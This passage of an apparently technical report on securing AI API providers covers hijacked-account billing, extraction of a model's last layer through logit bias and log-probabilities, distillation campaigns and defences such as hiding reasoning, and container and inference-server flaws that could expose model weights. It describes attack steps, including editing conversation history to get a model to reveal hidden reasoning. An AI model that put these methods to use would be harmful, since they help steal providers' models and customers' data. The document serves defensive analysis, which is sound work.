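At METR's rate, the provider has time to call the customer and become nearly certain that the account is hijacked before stopping it. At the highest rate, a single alarm from the detector in the earlier example would justify stopping the account, even though the alarm has only a 0.9% chance of being right. A provider that follows the same procedure for every alarm will therefore be too slow in some cases and too harsh in others.

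The calculation leaves out harm to third parties. If the account has access to a restricted model that can write exploits, the provider should cut it off on much weaker evidence. The calculation also leaves out outages that cause harm beyond lost money. If a sudden stop could make a hospital's triage system fail, slowing the account and calling someone is better. Customers can lower *C* by giving each program its own key.

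Alarms based on billing often come too late to cut off a hijacked account. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of the family behind a small Brazilian tyre shop describes a $14,000 charge. An automatic warning of suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. The provider can instead base its alarms on the tokens its servers count as they answer each request.

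### Who pays for the fraudulent use

Contracts generally make the customer pay, as Anthropic's commercial terms do. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google representative cited the company's shared responsibility model and indicated that the $82,314 bill would probably stand. The developers said the bill could bankrupt them.

Customers have described several other disputes with Google on its forum:

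| Amount | What the customer says happened |
|---|---|
| $9,337 | Google warned of suspicious activity, the customer replied within 44 minutes, and Google later refused the claim although it had confirmed the hijacking |
| $14,000 | The tyre shop reported the charges within hours and asked for a full refund |
| About $19,000 | The case was still open after two months |

The first of these comes from *Massive Overbilling by Gemini API* and the last from *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*. They are the customers' own accounts and don't include Google's side. They probably make the situation look worse than it is, because a customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to post about it. In METR's case the provider bore the cost, but only because METR was using free credits.

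The usual argument for charging the customer is that it gives customers a reason to protect their keys. If the provider always paid, some customers might also report their own use as theft. A provider can't easily disprove that, especially if it hasn't kept any prompts.

But the argument gets weaker as the theft goes on, because the provider is the one that can see it happening. The Mexican company's bill grew by an average of about $1,715 an hour, so the thief would have passed its usual monthly spending in a little over six minutes. Even if the customer is to blame for those six minutes, it is harder to blame it for the other 47 hours. The argument is weaker still when the provider changed what a key could do. The key in the $19,000 dispute was made for Google Maps in 2018, years before Gemini existed.

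A fairer rule would make the customer pay for usage up to the point where a reasonable detector would have raised an alarm, and make the provider pay for usage after that. At present, a provider can bill the customer for the thief's requests and may also disclaim liability for wrongful suspensions, so late detection and wrongful suspension both cost it little directly. Making the provider pay for late detection would give it a financial reason to detect hijackings sooner. It could also make the provider too quick to suspend accounts, so the contract would need to compensate customers for wrongful suspensions.

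## Limiting what a model's answers reveal about the model

Anyone who can send a model enough requests, whether from a legitimate account or a hijacked one, can learn something about it from its answers. People use "model theft" for two versions of this. In parameter recovery, the attacker calculates some of the model's weights. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers, and the copy can be useful even if it shares no weights with the original.

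Providers can make parameter recovery much harder by restricting a couple of API options. Distillation is harder to prevent because it works with ordinary answers, which are what honest customers pay for.

### How token scores reveal the last layer

A language model writes one token at a time. Before it picks the next one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The body of the network condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector *h*. The last layer, a matrix of weights *W* with one row for each token, then turns those numbers into scores:

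*z = W × h*

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden vector. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, for example, while the first LLaMA models, whose weights are public, have hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The scores, one per token, therefore contain far fewer independent values than there are tokens. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, every possible set of scores lies on one flat plane. Once an observer has seen two different sets, every later set is a mixture of those two. In a real model, this happens after *d* sets, where *d* is the length of the hidden vector.

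Two groups independently turned this into an attack in March 2024: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. It has three steps:

1. The attacker sends more than *d* different prompts and collects the scores in one large matrix.
2. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition measures how much the matrix varies in each independent direction. About *d* of the resulting values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the drop reveals the hidden size.
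3. The same calculation produces a matrix equal to *W × G*, where *G* is an unknown *d* by *d* matrix.

The attacker therefore gets the last layer only up to a linear change. The scores can't settle what *G* is, because a model with the altered last layer and a correspondingly altered hidden vector would give exactly the same ones:

*(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h) = W × h*

Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models. For five of them, their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

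### What it cost in 2024

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are scores shifted by a constant, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens to steer the model's vocabulary. Together, these two features were enough to recover the full list.

The attacker picks the most likely token, *R*, as a reference and adds a large bias *B* to four others, which pushes them into the top five. All five log-probabilities (*y*) in that answer contain the same constant, so subtracting one from another removes it:

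*zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B*

Each request reveals four scores, so getting scores for all 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Recovering the last layer of a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 102 million requests. Finding only the hidden size would take about four million, because the attacker needs scores for just over 4,096 tokens per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

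| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,096.

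This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed model of this kind, but the last layer is a tiny part of the model and can't be run on its own. A last layer of 4,096 by 100,000 has about 410 million weights, or 0.04% of a trillion-parameter model, and a hidden vector four times longer would raise that share to only 0.16%. The hidden size is probably more useful to a competitor, because it gives a hint of the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those layers are not linear.

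### What still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The options that Carlini and colleagues set out all have some cost:

- Removing the bias option stops the attack, but some customers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use.
- Refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive. It remains possible, because an attacker can work out a score by adjusting the bias until a different token wins.
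- Adding noise to the scores can prevent the attack but may make the model less useful.
- Padding the last layer with extra dimensions that carry random noise misleads the attacker about the model's size. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions, with no material effect on its predictions.

The APIs for Gemini and several OpenAI models still return the top 20 scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that those scores can be used to predict, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that nobody had asked the model about. This leaks information about the input more than about the weights, so it matters mainly when one party supplies the input and another sees the scores.

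Showing only the top scores can also leave little hidden. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), if an API returns true log-probabilities, the attacker's uncertainty at each position is limited to the hidden tokens' total probability. If the 20 visible tokens add up to 98%, the attacker lacks only the division of the remaining 2%.

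Recovering a whole network still works only under laboratory conditions. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the network's final decisions, but it targets simple, fully connected networks whose design the attacker already knows. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), several stages use information that no API provides, such as the true weights of earlier layers, so the researchers call their results "assisted extraction."

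Returning some scores can also benefit customers. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the space a model's scores occupy identifies the model, so customers can use it to check whether a provider has updated or replaced a model without telling them. The same check could expose a reseller who sells a cheap model under an expensive one's name. On this evidence, a provider can reasonably keep returning a few top scores, provided that customers can't use a bias to choose which tokens appear.

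### Three distillation campaigns

None of these restrictions stops distillation, because a student model can learn from text alone, and it may not need much. *DistillGuard* (2026) mentions attackers replicating a model's capabilities with a few thousand requests that cost tens of dollars. This is more plausible for a narrow skill than for a general-purpose model.

The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 were far larger. MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of their more than 16 million exchanges:

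| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted | What Anthropic says gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer control, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
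| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model a method to copy as well as a result. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a lab can use those grades to train its own model by trial and error.

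Individual requests looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which a real business might also request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

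Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its attributions because it has not published the underlying logs. But other American companies have made similar accusations. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a House committee that month about continuing attempts by DeepSeek, including "new, obfuscated methods". Lawfare mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

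On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic named. The agencies accuse Moonshot, for example, of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But they also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns but present no direct evidence.

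The accused laboratories' side is largely missing. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply from them. China's reported response has focused on the threat of American restrictions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

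### Whether hijacked customers supply the answers

The accounts in Anthropic's February report were fraudulent, not hijacked, so the report is not evidence that distillers use compromised customers.

The evidence for such a link is indirect. According to the three US agencies, the Chinese laboratories get some of their access through transfer stations, and Unit 42 found that some resellers in that market use stolen credentials. Some distillation requests have therefore probably used a victim's key. But Anthropic doesn't describe a case, and SecureWorld's detailed summary of the advisory doesn't mention one. The advisory puts more emphasis on premium subscriptions that the laboratories buy in bulk and share among their developers.

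Stolen keys stop working when the victim notices the bill, so a laboratory that needs months of steady access to distill a model may prefer to pay for it. Its routing system switches sellers automatically when a provider blocks one, so the laboratory can still end up using stolen keys without anyone there choosing to.

Distillers can also get answers without sending any requests. Martindale reports that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to stop distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A reseller that keeps its buyers' conversations could also sell them, as could an intruder who copies a customer's logs. The provider would see only ordinary use.

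### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide it or show only a summary, because it is very good training material. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

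Attackers then try to recover the hidden reasoning. Since a customer's software resends the conversation with each request, it can change the earlier messages and ask the model to reveal its earlier reasoning. OpenAI now ties each piece of protected reasoning to the messages before it. If the customer's software edits one of those messages, the API drops the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also scans the instructions a model sends to outside tools, in case they contain its reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

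Anthropic has a similar restriction called preserved thinking, which limits changes to the conversation history. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. But Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so the figure would be the same if some distillers had moved to accounts it doesn't suspect or had bought conversations instead.

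Preserved thinking also leaves a gap that makes older accounts more attractive to hijackers. It covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation abuse there. A distiller who wants reasoning from Opus 5.5 therefore has a reason to look for an older account, such as one hijacked from an honest business.

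These rules take some freedom from honest developers, who may have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening it or trying a different question halfway through. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, since it often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Providers could partly address this objection by showing full reasoning to vetted customers, but those accounts would then need the same kind of protection as restricted models.

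### Limits and classifiers

Volume limits do little against a distiller with many accounts. If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges, the roughly 24,000 accounts in its February report could still have collected about 24 million, more than the three campaigns did. A cap that low would also block many legitimate businesses. The US agencies suggest looking for more selective signs, such as new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, or subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company would.

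Classifiers look at the requests themselves. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a problem of monitoring traffic, because the signal in one request may be weak but builds up over many. Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score, and distillation requests score on average a tenth of a standard deviation above honest ones. One request then tells the provider almost nothing. If the provider averages the scores of *n* independent requests, the gap grows with the square root of *n*:

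*gap = 0.1 × √n standard deviations*

With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, the provider would catch this many distillers:

| Requests from each account | Distilling accounts caught |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 700 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

The campaigns in Anthropic's report averaged just under 700 exchanges per account. The distillers could have moved from the second row of the table to the first by opening seven times as many accounts. The provider can undo this by linking accounts through payment details or timing and adding their requests together. Real classifiers will do worse than the table's figures, because one customer's requests tend to be similar and so are not independent.

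Classifiers also block some legitimate work. People who test models or generate practice data for their own staff send large numbers of similar prompts, much as distillers do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the new classifiers' decisions are false positives, but that customers can be charged for a blocked request even though they get no answer. If that rate applies to each request, a customer who sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Refunding those charges would be a cheap way to make the defence fairer.

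### Degrading and marking answers

Instead of blocking suspected distillers, providers can also give them answers that are less useful for training. Distillers may not notice slightly worse answers, whereas a ban would prompt them to switch accounts. The US agencies recommend this approach, and suggest making the reasoning shallower or changing the style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents one version, which changes the style of answers after a separate detector flags the user. It doesn't address the detector's accuracy, which almost entirely determines how much the method harms honest users.

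The evidence that this works is mixed. *DistillGuard* found that defences which alter the output are generally not enough to prevent distillation. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, studied one such defence and found that its success depended on how many requests they assumed the attacker could make, how much other data it had, and how it used the API. A provider should check which attacker a defence was tested against before relying on it. The agencies also say that Chinese laboratories check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures, so they may soon notice that the output has been altered.

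An honest customer whom the detector flags by mistake gets worse answers without knowing why, and can't appeal. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that its limits on the model's help with building frontier AI models would be invisible to users, unlike its distillation safeguards (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). The company then apologised and called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Three months later the US agencies recommended secret changes to answers. Providers that follow this advice should at least change answers only for accounts with several independent signs of distillation, and have a person check any established customer first.

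A watermark can help prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's word choices, and a student model trained on enough of those answers can pick up the same bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to test for this by querying the suspect model, without access to its weights. Further training may weaken the watermark. Watermarking also slightly changes the text every honest customer receives. A faulty test could support a false accusation, so a provider needs to know how often the test flags models that weren't trained on the provider's answers.

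Providers can share signals to counter distillers who spread their requests across companies. The US agencies want model makers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare what they see. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have. With sharing, one provider's mistake could get an honest customer shut out everywhere. Providers can reduce that risk by sharing technical details, such as addresses and payment patterns, and letting each company make its own decision about the customer.

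### The dispute over whether distillation is theft

Critics have several good reasons to object to calling distillation "theft". The provider still has its model, nobody has copied its weights, and the distiller has often paid for the answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and CyberScoop notes that researchers distil other people's models for legitimate work. It also reports that writers, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies, saying the companies trained on their work illegally.

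Anthropic objects partly to how the laboratories got access. They broke its terms and regional restrictions, and hid behind fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Both arguments can be right even if training on another model's answers is not theft. The deception is easier to condemn, because it would be wrong whatever the laboratories did with the answers.

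People also differ on how much distillation achieves. In an April memorandum, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. The House committee's November report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Both can be true, since a copy can fall short of the original and still save its maker years of work.

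The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, which would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In his memorandum the next day, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with AI companies. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

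By October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts American exports to foreign organisations. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the act. The House committee's report of 20 November recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of threat information.

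Tighter defences against distillation may already be slowing Chinese developers, but their effect is hard to separate from the effect of chip restrictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That estimate concerns access to chips and would hold even if Moonshot could distil as freely as before.

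## Isolating customers' code and models on shared servers

On platforms that run customers' own programs and models, an attacker who takes over a customer's account can run code without any further break-in. How much further the attacker gets depends on how well the operator isolates that customer's tenant from other tenants and from the operator's own systems.

### Why AI platforms run customers' code

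Customers upload models they have trained themselves for the platform to run. They also send fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further on the customer's data, sometimes with the customer's own script. More recently, platforms have also begun to run code for agents, which often write short programs to analyse data and need a sandbox to run them in.

In many common formats, an uploaded model is closer to a program than to plain data. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, explains that PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, saves them by default in Python's pickle format. A pickle file can carry instructions that run as soon as a computer opens it. Some platforms instead accept a container, which packages a program and gives it its own view of the files and network on a shared machine.

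Customers' code often runs under an identity that belongs to the operator. On Google's Vertex AI, anyone with permission to create a custom training job could run any program inside a project that Google manages. The logs then record that a training job ran, which doesn't help anyone looking for an attacker.

### What Wiz reached on three platforms in 2024

Wiz tested Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and try them out. Any user could upload a model, so the researchers copied a public one, added their own code and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scans pickle files for malicious code, but it still ran the files it flagged because so many legitimate models use the format. When the researchers requested a prediction from their model, their code ran in a container.

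From there the researchers could reach the machine's metadata service, the internal address where a cloud server collects its credentials. These credentials belonged to the machine rather than the customer, and the researchers could use them to list the other containers in the cluster (the group of machines running the service) and read stored secrets. Wiz recommended limiting how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel, so that it reaches the machine but not its containers.

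Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications. The researchers found that a running application was well isolated but the process that built it was not. The build process could write to an internal store that also held other customers' applications, so an attacker could have replaced those with altered copies. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal stores.

At Replicate, which runs models for its customers, the container was better isolated. The researchers could upload their own container and had administrator rights inside it, but it had no credentials for the cluster and no easy way onto the host machine. But it shared its network with a neighbouring container that had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of requests. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers inserted their own commands into that connection, which was already authenticated.

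The queue served many customers, so an attacker could have read and changed their prompts and answers. The researchers showed this on a second account of their own. Replicate added protections soon after Wiz reported the problem in January 2024. Encrypting and authenticating the traffic would have stopped the injection, and a separate queue for each customer would have left very little to steal.

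SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, took longer to fix. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers started with an ordinary customer's permission to create AI projects. A network filter ran beside each customer's container and blocked its access to the internal network. SAP stopped customers from running containers as administrator but let them use the filter's own user ID, whose traffic was exempt from the filter's rules.

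Once past the filter, the researchers found internal services that didn't require a login. One of them could install software on the cluster, which gave the researchers full control of the cluster and let them read the keys to customers' accounts at AWS and other companies. File shares on the same network held training data sorted by customer ID. SAP fixed the first flaw in about three weeks, but Wiz got around the fix 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP finished the fixes on 15 May, 111 days after the first report.

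Wiz sells cloud security software, and Hugging Face has since adopted some of it, so Wiz has an interest in presenting these problems as widespread. But Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP all worked with Wiz to fix them. Wiz says no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. At all three platforms, most of the potential damage came through internal systems that trusted the traffic reaching them too much.

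### The software that connects containers to GPUs

An operator could have prevented much of this with better settings, but it has less control over flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. This software lets containers use GPUs, the chips most models run on, and parts of it need full privileges on the host machine to do so.

In a conference talk, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho described a 2024 flaw in a container toolkit. The toolkit checked a list of files it was about to connect to the container, then connected them one at a time. Connecting one file could change where the next one led, after the check had passed. A customer who controlled the container could use this to reach the host's entire file system.

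The researchers tried the attack on two platforms. At Replicate, the host held the password to the shared queue, which gave them another way to reach the same kind of data. At DigitalOcean, a host held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which exposed customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity (The Hacker News, 2025). When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges, and the helper accepted settings from the customer's container. A malicious setting could make the helper run the customer's code as administrator of the whole machine. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7, though it affected the oldest versions only in one mode. NVIDIA announced the fix, version 1.17.8, on 15 July 2025,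 about two months after Wiz reported the flaw. Operators that couldn't update immediately could turn the helper off.

Updates don't protect an operator from a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Wiz therefore advises operators to assume that the container will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier around it, such as a virtual machine.

### Flaws that an API request can trigger

Customers who can't upload code still send text, images and video, which complicated software on the inference server has to process. If a crafted request makes that software run an attacker's code, the attacker can reach the machine that holds the weights with just an ordinary API key.

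The best-documented flaws are in vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Triton, three open-source programs for running models. Some hosting companies use these programs directly. The largest AI companies keep much of their inference software private, so these flaws don't show how secure their servers are.

| Software and date | What a request could do | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, August 2025 | Read and change the server's private memory, and possibly take it over | The server let clients name its own internal memory | Version 25.07 |
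| vLLM, November 2025 | Crash the server, and possibly run code | Unsafe unpacking of numbers sent in place of text | Version 0.11.1 |
| vLLM, February 2026 | Run code, if the server handles video | A memory address in an error message, plus a flaw in a video decoder | Version 0.14.1, but one leak remained |
| SGLang, July 2026 | Make the server read its own files or contact internal systems | Unchecked image links | None when published |
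| SGLang, July 2026 | Copy all the weights, if the operator has set no API key | Functions for sending weights between machines were open to outsiders | None when published |
| SGLang, October 2026 | Run code | The server treated some input as program code | Affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 |

The Triton attack needed only standard API calls. To save time, Triton lets a program on the same machine pass it data through a named area of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that an oversized request produced an error message containing the name of an area Triton used internally. The attacker could then give that name back to the server as their own, because Triton didn't check who owned the area. NVIDIA fixed the flaws, and Wiz withheld the last steps needed to take over the server.

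The vLLM flaw from November 2025 concerned prompt embeddings, lists of numbers that a customer can send instead of text. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needed only low privileges, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) says that every user with access to that part of the API could exploit the flaw. This is the most direct example of how a stolen customer key could help an attacker reach the model weights, at least on servers that accept embeddings.

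The video flaw was worse. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers can't easily find it. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that revealed one of those addresses. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then send a link to a malicious video, which would overflow the decoder's memory and run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

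Requiring an API key didn't necessarily protect a server, because one route into it processed the malicious data before checking the key, according to GitLab's advisory. But servers without a video model were safe, and Orca Security knew of no publicly confirmed attacks when it described the flaw. The fix was incomplete. In July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) reported that the part of vLLM that imitates Anthropic's API still revealed memory addresses, though it rated the severity of this leak at only 5.3.

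In early 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described flaws in how SGLang unpacked data from its internal connections, which version 0.5.10 fixed. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) added three more in May, when no patch was available and SGLang's maintainers had not responded. In July, CERT/CC published another six without patches, including the one that could let an attacker copy the weights. The flaw described in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) first appears in version 0.5.10, so operators who installed that version to fix the early 2026 flaws also installed this one.

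How serious such a flaw is for a hosted provider depends on which requests its gateway lets through. Customers don't need functions that load weights or send them between servers, so the gateway can refuse calls to every function except the few they do need. That would stop an outside customer from exploiting the weight-copying flaw in SGLang even before a patch existed.

A gateway can't block a malicious video this way without also blocking ordinary videos. The provider can instead fetch and decode media on a separate machine that has no weights and no access to internal systems, then pass only the pixels to the inference server. The Triton and vLLM attacks both used information from an error message, so the provider can also replace detailed error messages with a short code and keep the details in its own logs. These measures delay attackers, but the provider still has to patch quickly,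 because someone who controls the inference server can try to copy the weights out.

### File formats that carry only data

An operator can stop some attacks before any customer code runs by refusing pickle files, which can execute code when loaded. The safetensors format instead holds the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no executable code. Using it barely affects speed, but customers have to convert their older models, so Hugging Face kept accepting pickle.

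A safe format helps only if the rest of the software treats the model as data. Model files often include a chat template, which tells the server how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. The Hacker News' *SGLang CVE-2026-5760 (CVSS 9.8) Enables RCE via Malicious GGUF Model Files* describes how a malicious file in GGUF, a format for storing weights, could make SGLang run an attacker's commands. The commands were in the chat template, so the weights could be harmless.

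Some models also need extra code from the site where the customer found them. vLLM has a setting to block this code, but NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that versions before 0.14.0 could load the code anyway. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a later flaw that made vLLM ignore the setting for two types of model. An operator should therefore inspect and convert uploaded models in a sandbox, even if it accepts only data formats.

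### Containers, filtered kernels and virtual machines

The operator has to choose how much of the machine a customer's code shares with other tenants. Programs constantly make system calls, which are requests to the operating system's core, the kernel, to open files, send data or provide memory.

Containers on one machine share its kernel. They run at nearly full speed and use little extra memory, but a serious flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged helper program such as NVIDIA's, can expose every customer on the machine.

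gVisor, made by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, in a program with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to break gVisor before attacking the host. This takes time. Young and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, memory allocation 2.5 times and opening certain files 216 times.

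How much gVisor slows a whole job depends on what the job does. If a job spends 5% of its time on system calls that become 2.2 times slower, it takes 6% longer. If it spends just 0.1% of its time opening files, and that becomes 216 times slower, it takes about 21% longer. gVisor's developers have since improved its file handling, so an operator should measure its own jobs before relying on these figures. A long GPU calculation should slow down less, because most of the work happens outside the kernel. But gVisor passes many GPU commands on to NVIDIA's driver, so an attacker may still be able to exploit flaws in the driver.

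A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the host gives it only a small set of simulated devices. Firecracker, which AWS built, makes these machines small enough to create one for each job. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that a machine started running its application in under 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5 MB of extra memory. A thousand such machines would need up to 5 GB of extra memory, and the start-up time would add about 0.02% to a ten-minute session.

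GPU jobs are harder to isolate cheaply. The safest common arrangement is to give a virtual machine the whole GPU while the job runs, then clear the GPU's memory before the next customer uses it. A small job can leave much of an expensive chip idle.

Separate hardware for each customer removes the shared kernel and the shared GPU altogether. The code runs at full speed, but the customer also pays for the hours when it runs nothing:

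*cost of a useful hour = hourly price ÷ share of the time in use*

Suppose a GPU server costs $20 an hour. Each hour of actual use costs $25 if several customers share the server and keep it busy 80% of the time, but $200 if a single customer has it and uses it 10% of the time.

| Barrier | What an attacker has to get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel or a privileged helper | Almost none |
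| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host | From a few per cent to much more, depending on the job |
| Small virtual machine | The virtual machine's own kernel, then the software that runs it | About an eighth of a second to start, and up to 5 MB of memory |
| Separate hardware | The network or the operator's management systems | Idle time, which can multiply the price |

Small virtual machines are probably the best default for programs that don't need a GPU. haitmg.pl, the site of a practitioner who tested Amazon's code sandbox, lists prices of $0.0895 per processor-hour and $0.00945 per gigabyte-hour of memory. A sandbox with one processor and 2 GB of memory would therefore cost about 11 cents an hour, which makes it hard to justify running strangers' code in plain containers.

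An operator that also serves its own closed model should keep customers' code off the machines that hold that model's weights. This requires only a rule for where jobs may run. An attacker who escapes from a sandbox would then still have to get across the network to reach the weights.

### What code can reach from inside a sandbox

A strongly isolated virtual machine offers little protection if the operator puts valuable credentials inside it. One example is Amazon's AgentCore, a set of tools for running AI agents, whose Code Interpreter runs each session in a Firecracker virtual machine.

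AgentCore's Python software kit includes a function that installs extra packages in the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published on 17 June, says that the function tried to block dangerous characters in package names but missed some, so an attacker could put a command in a package name. AWS replaced the list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but that rule also had a gap. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced the second fix, version 1.18.1, on 23 July.

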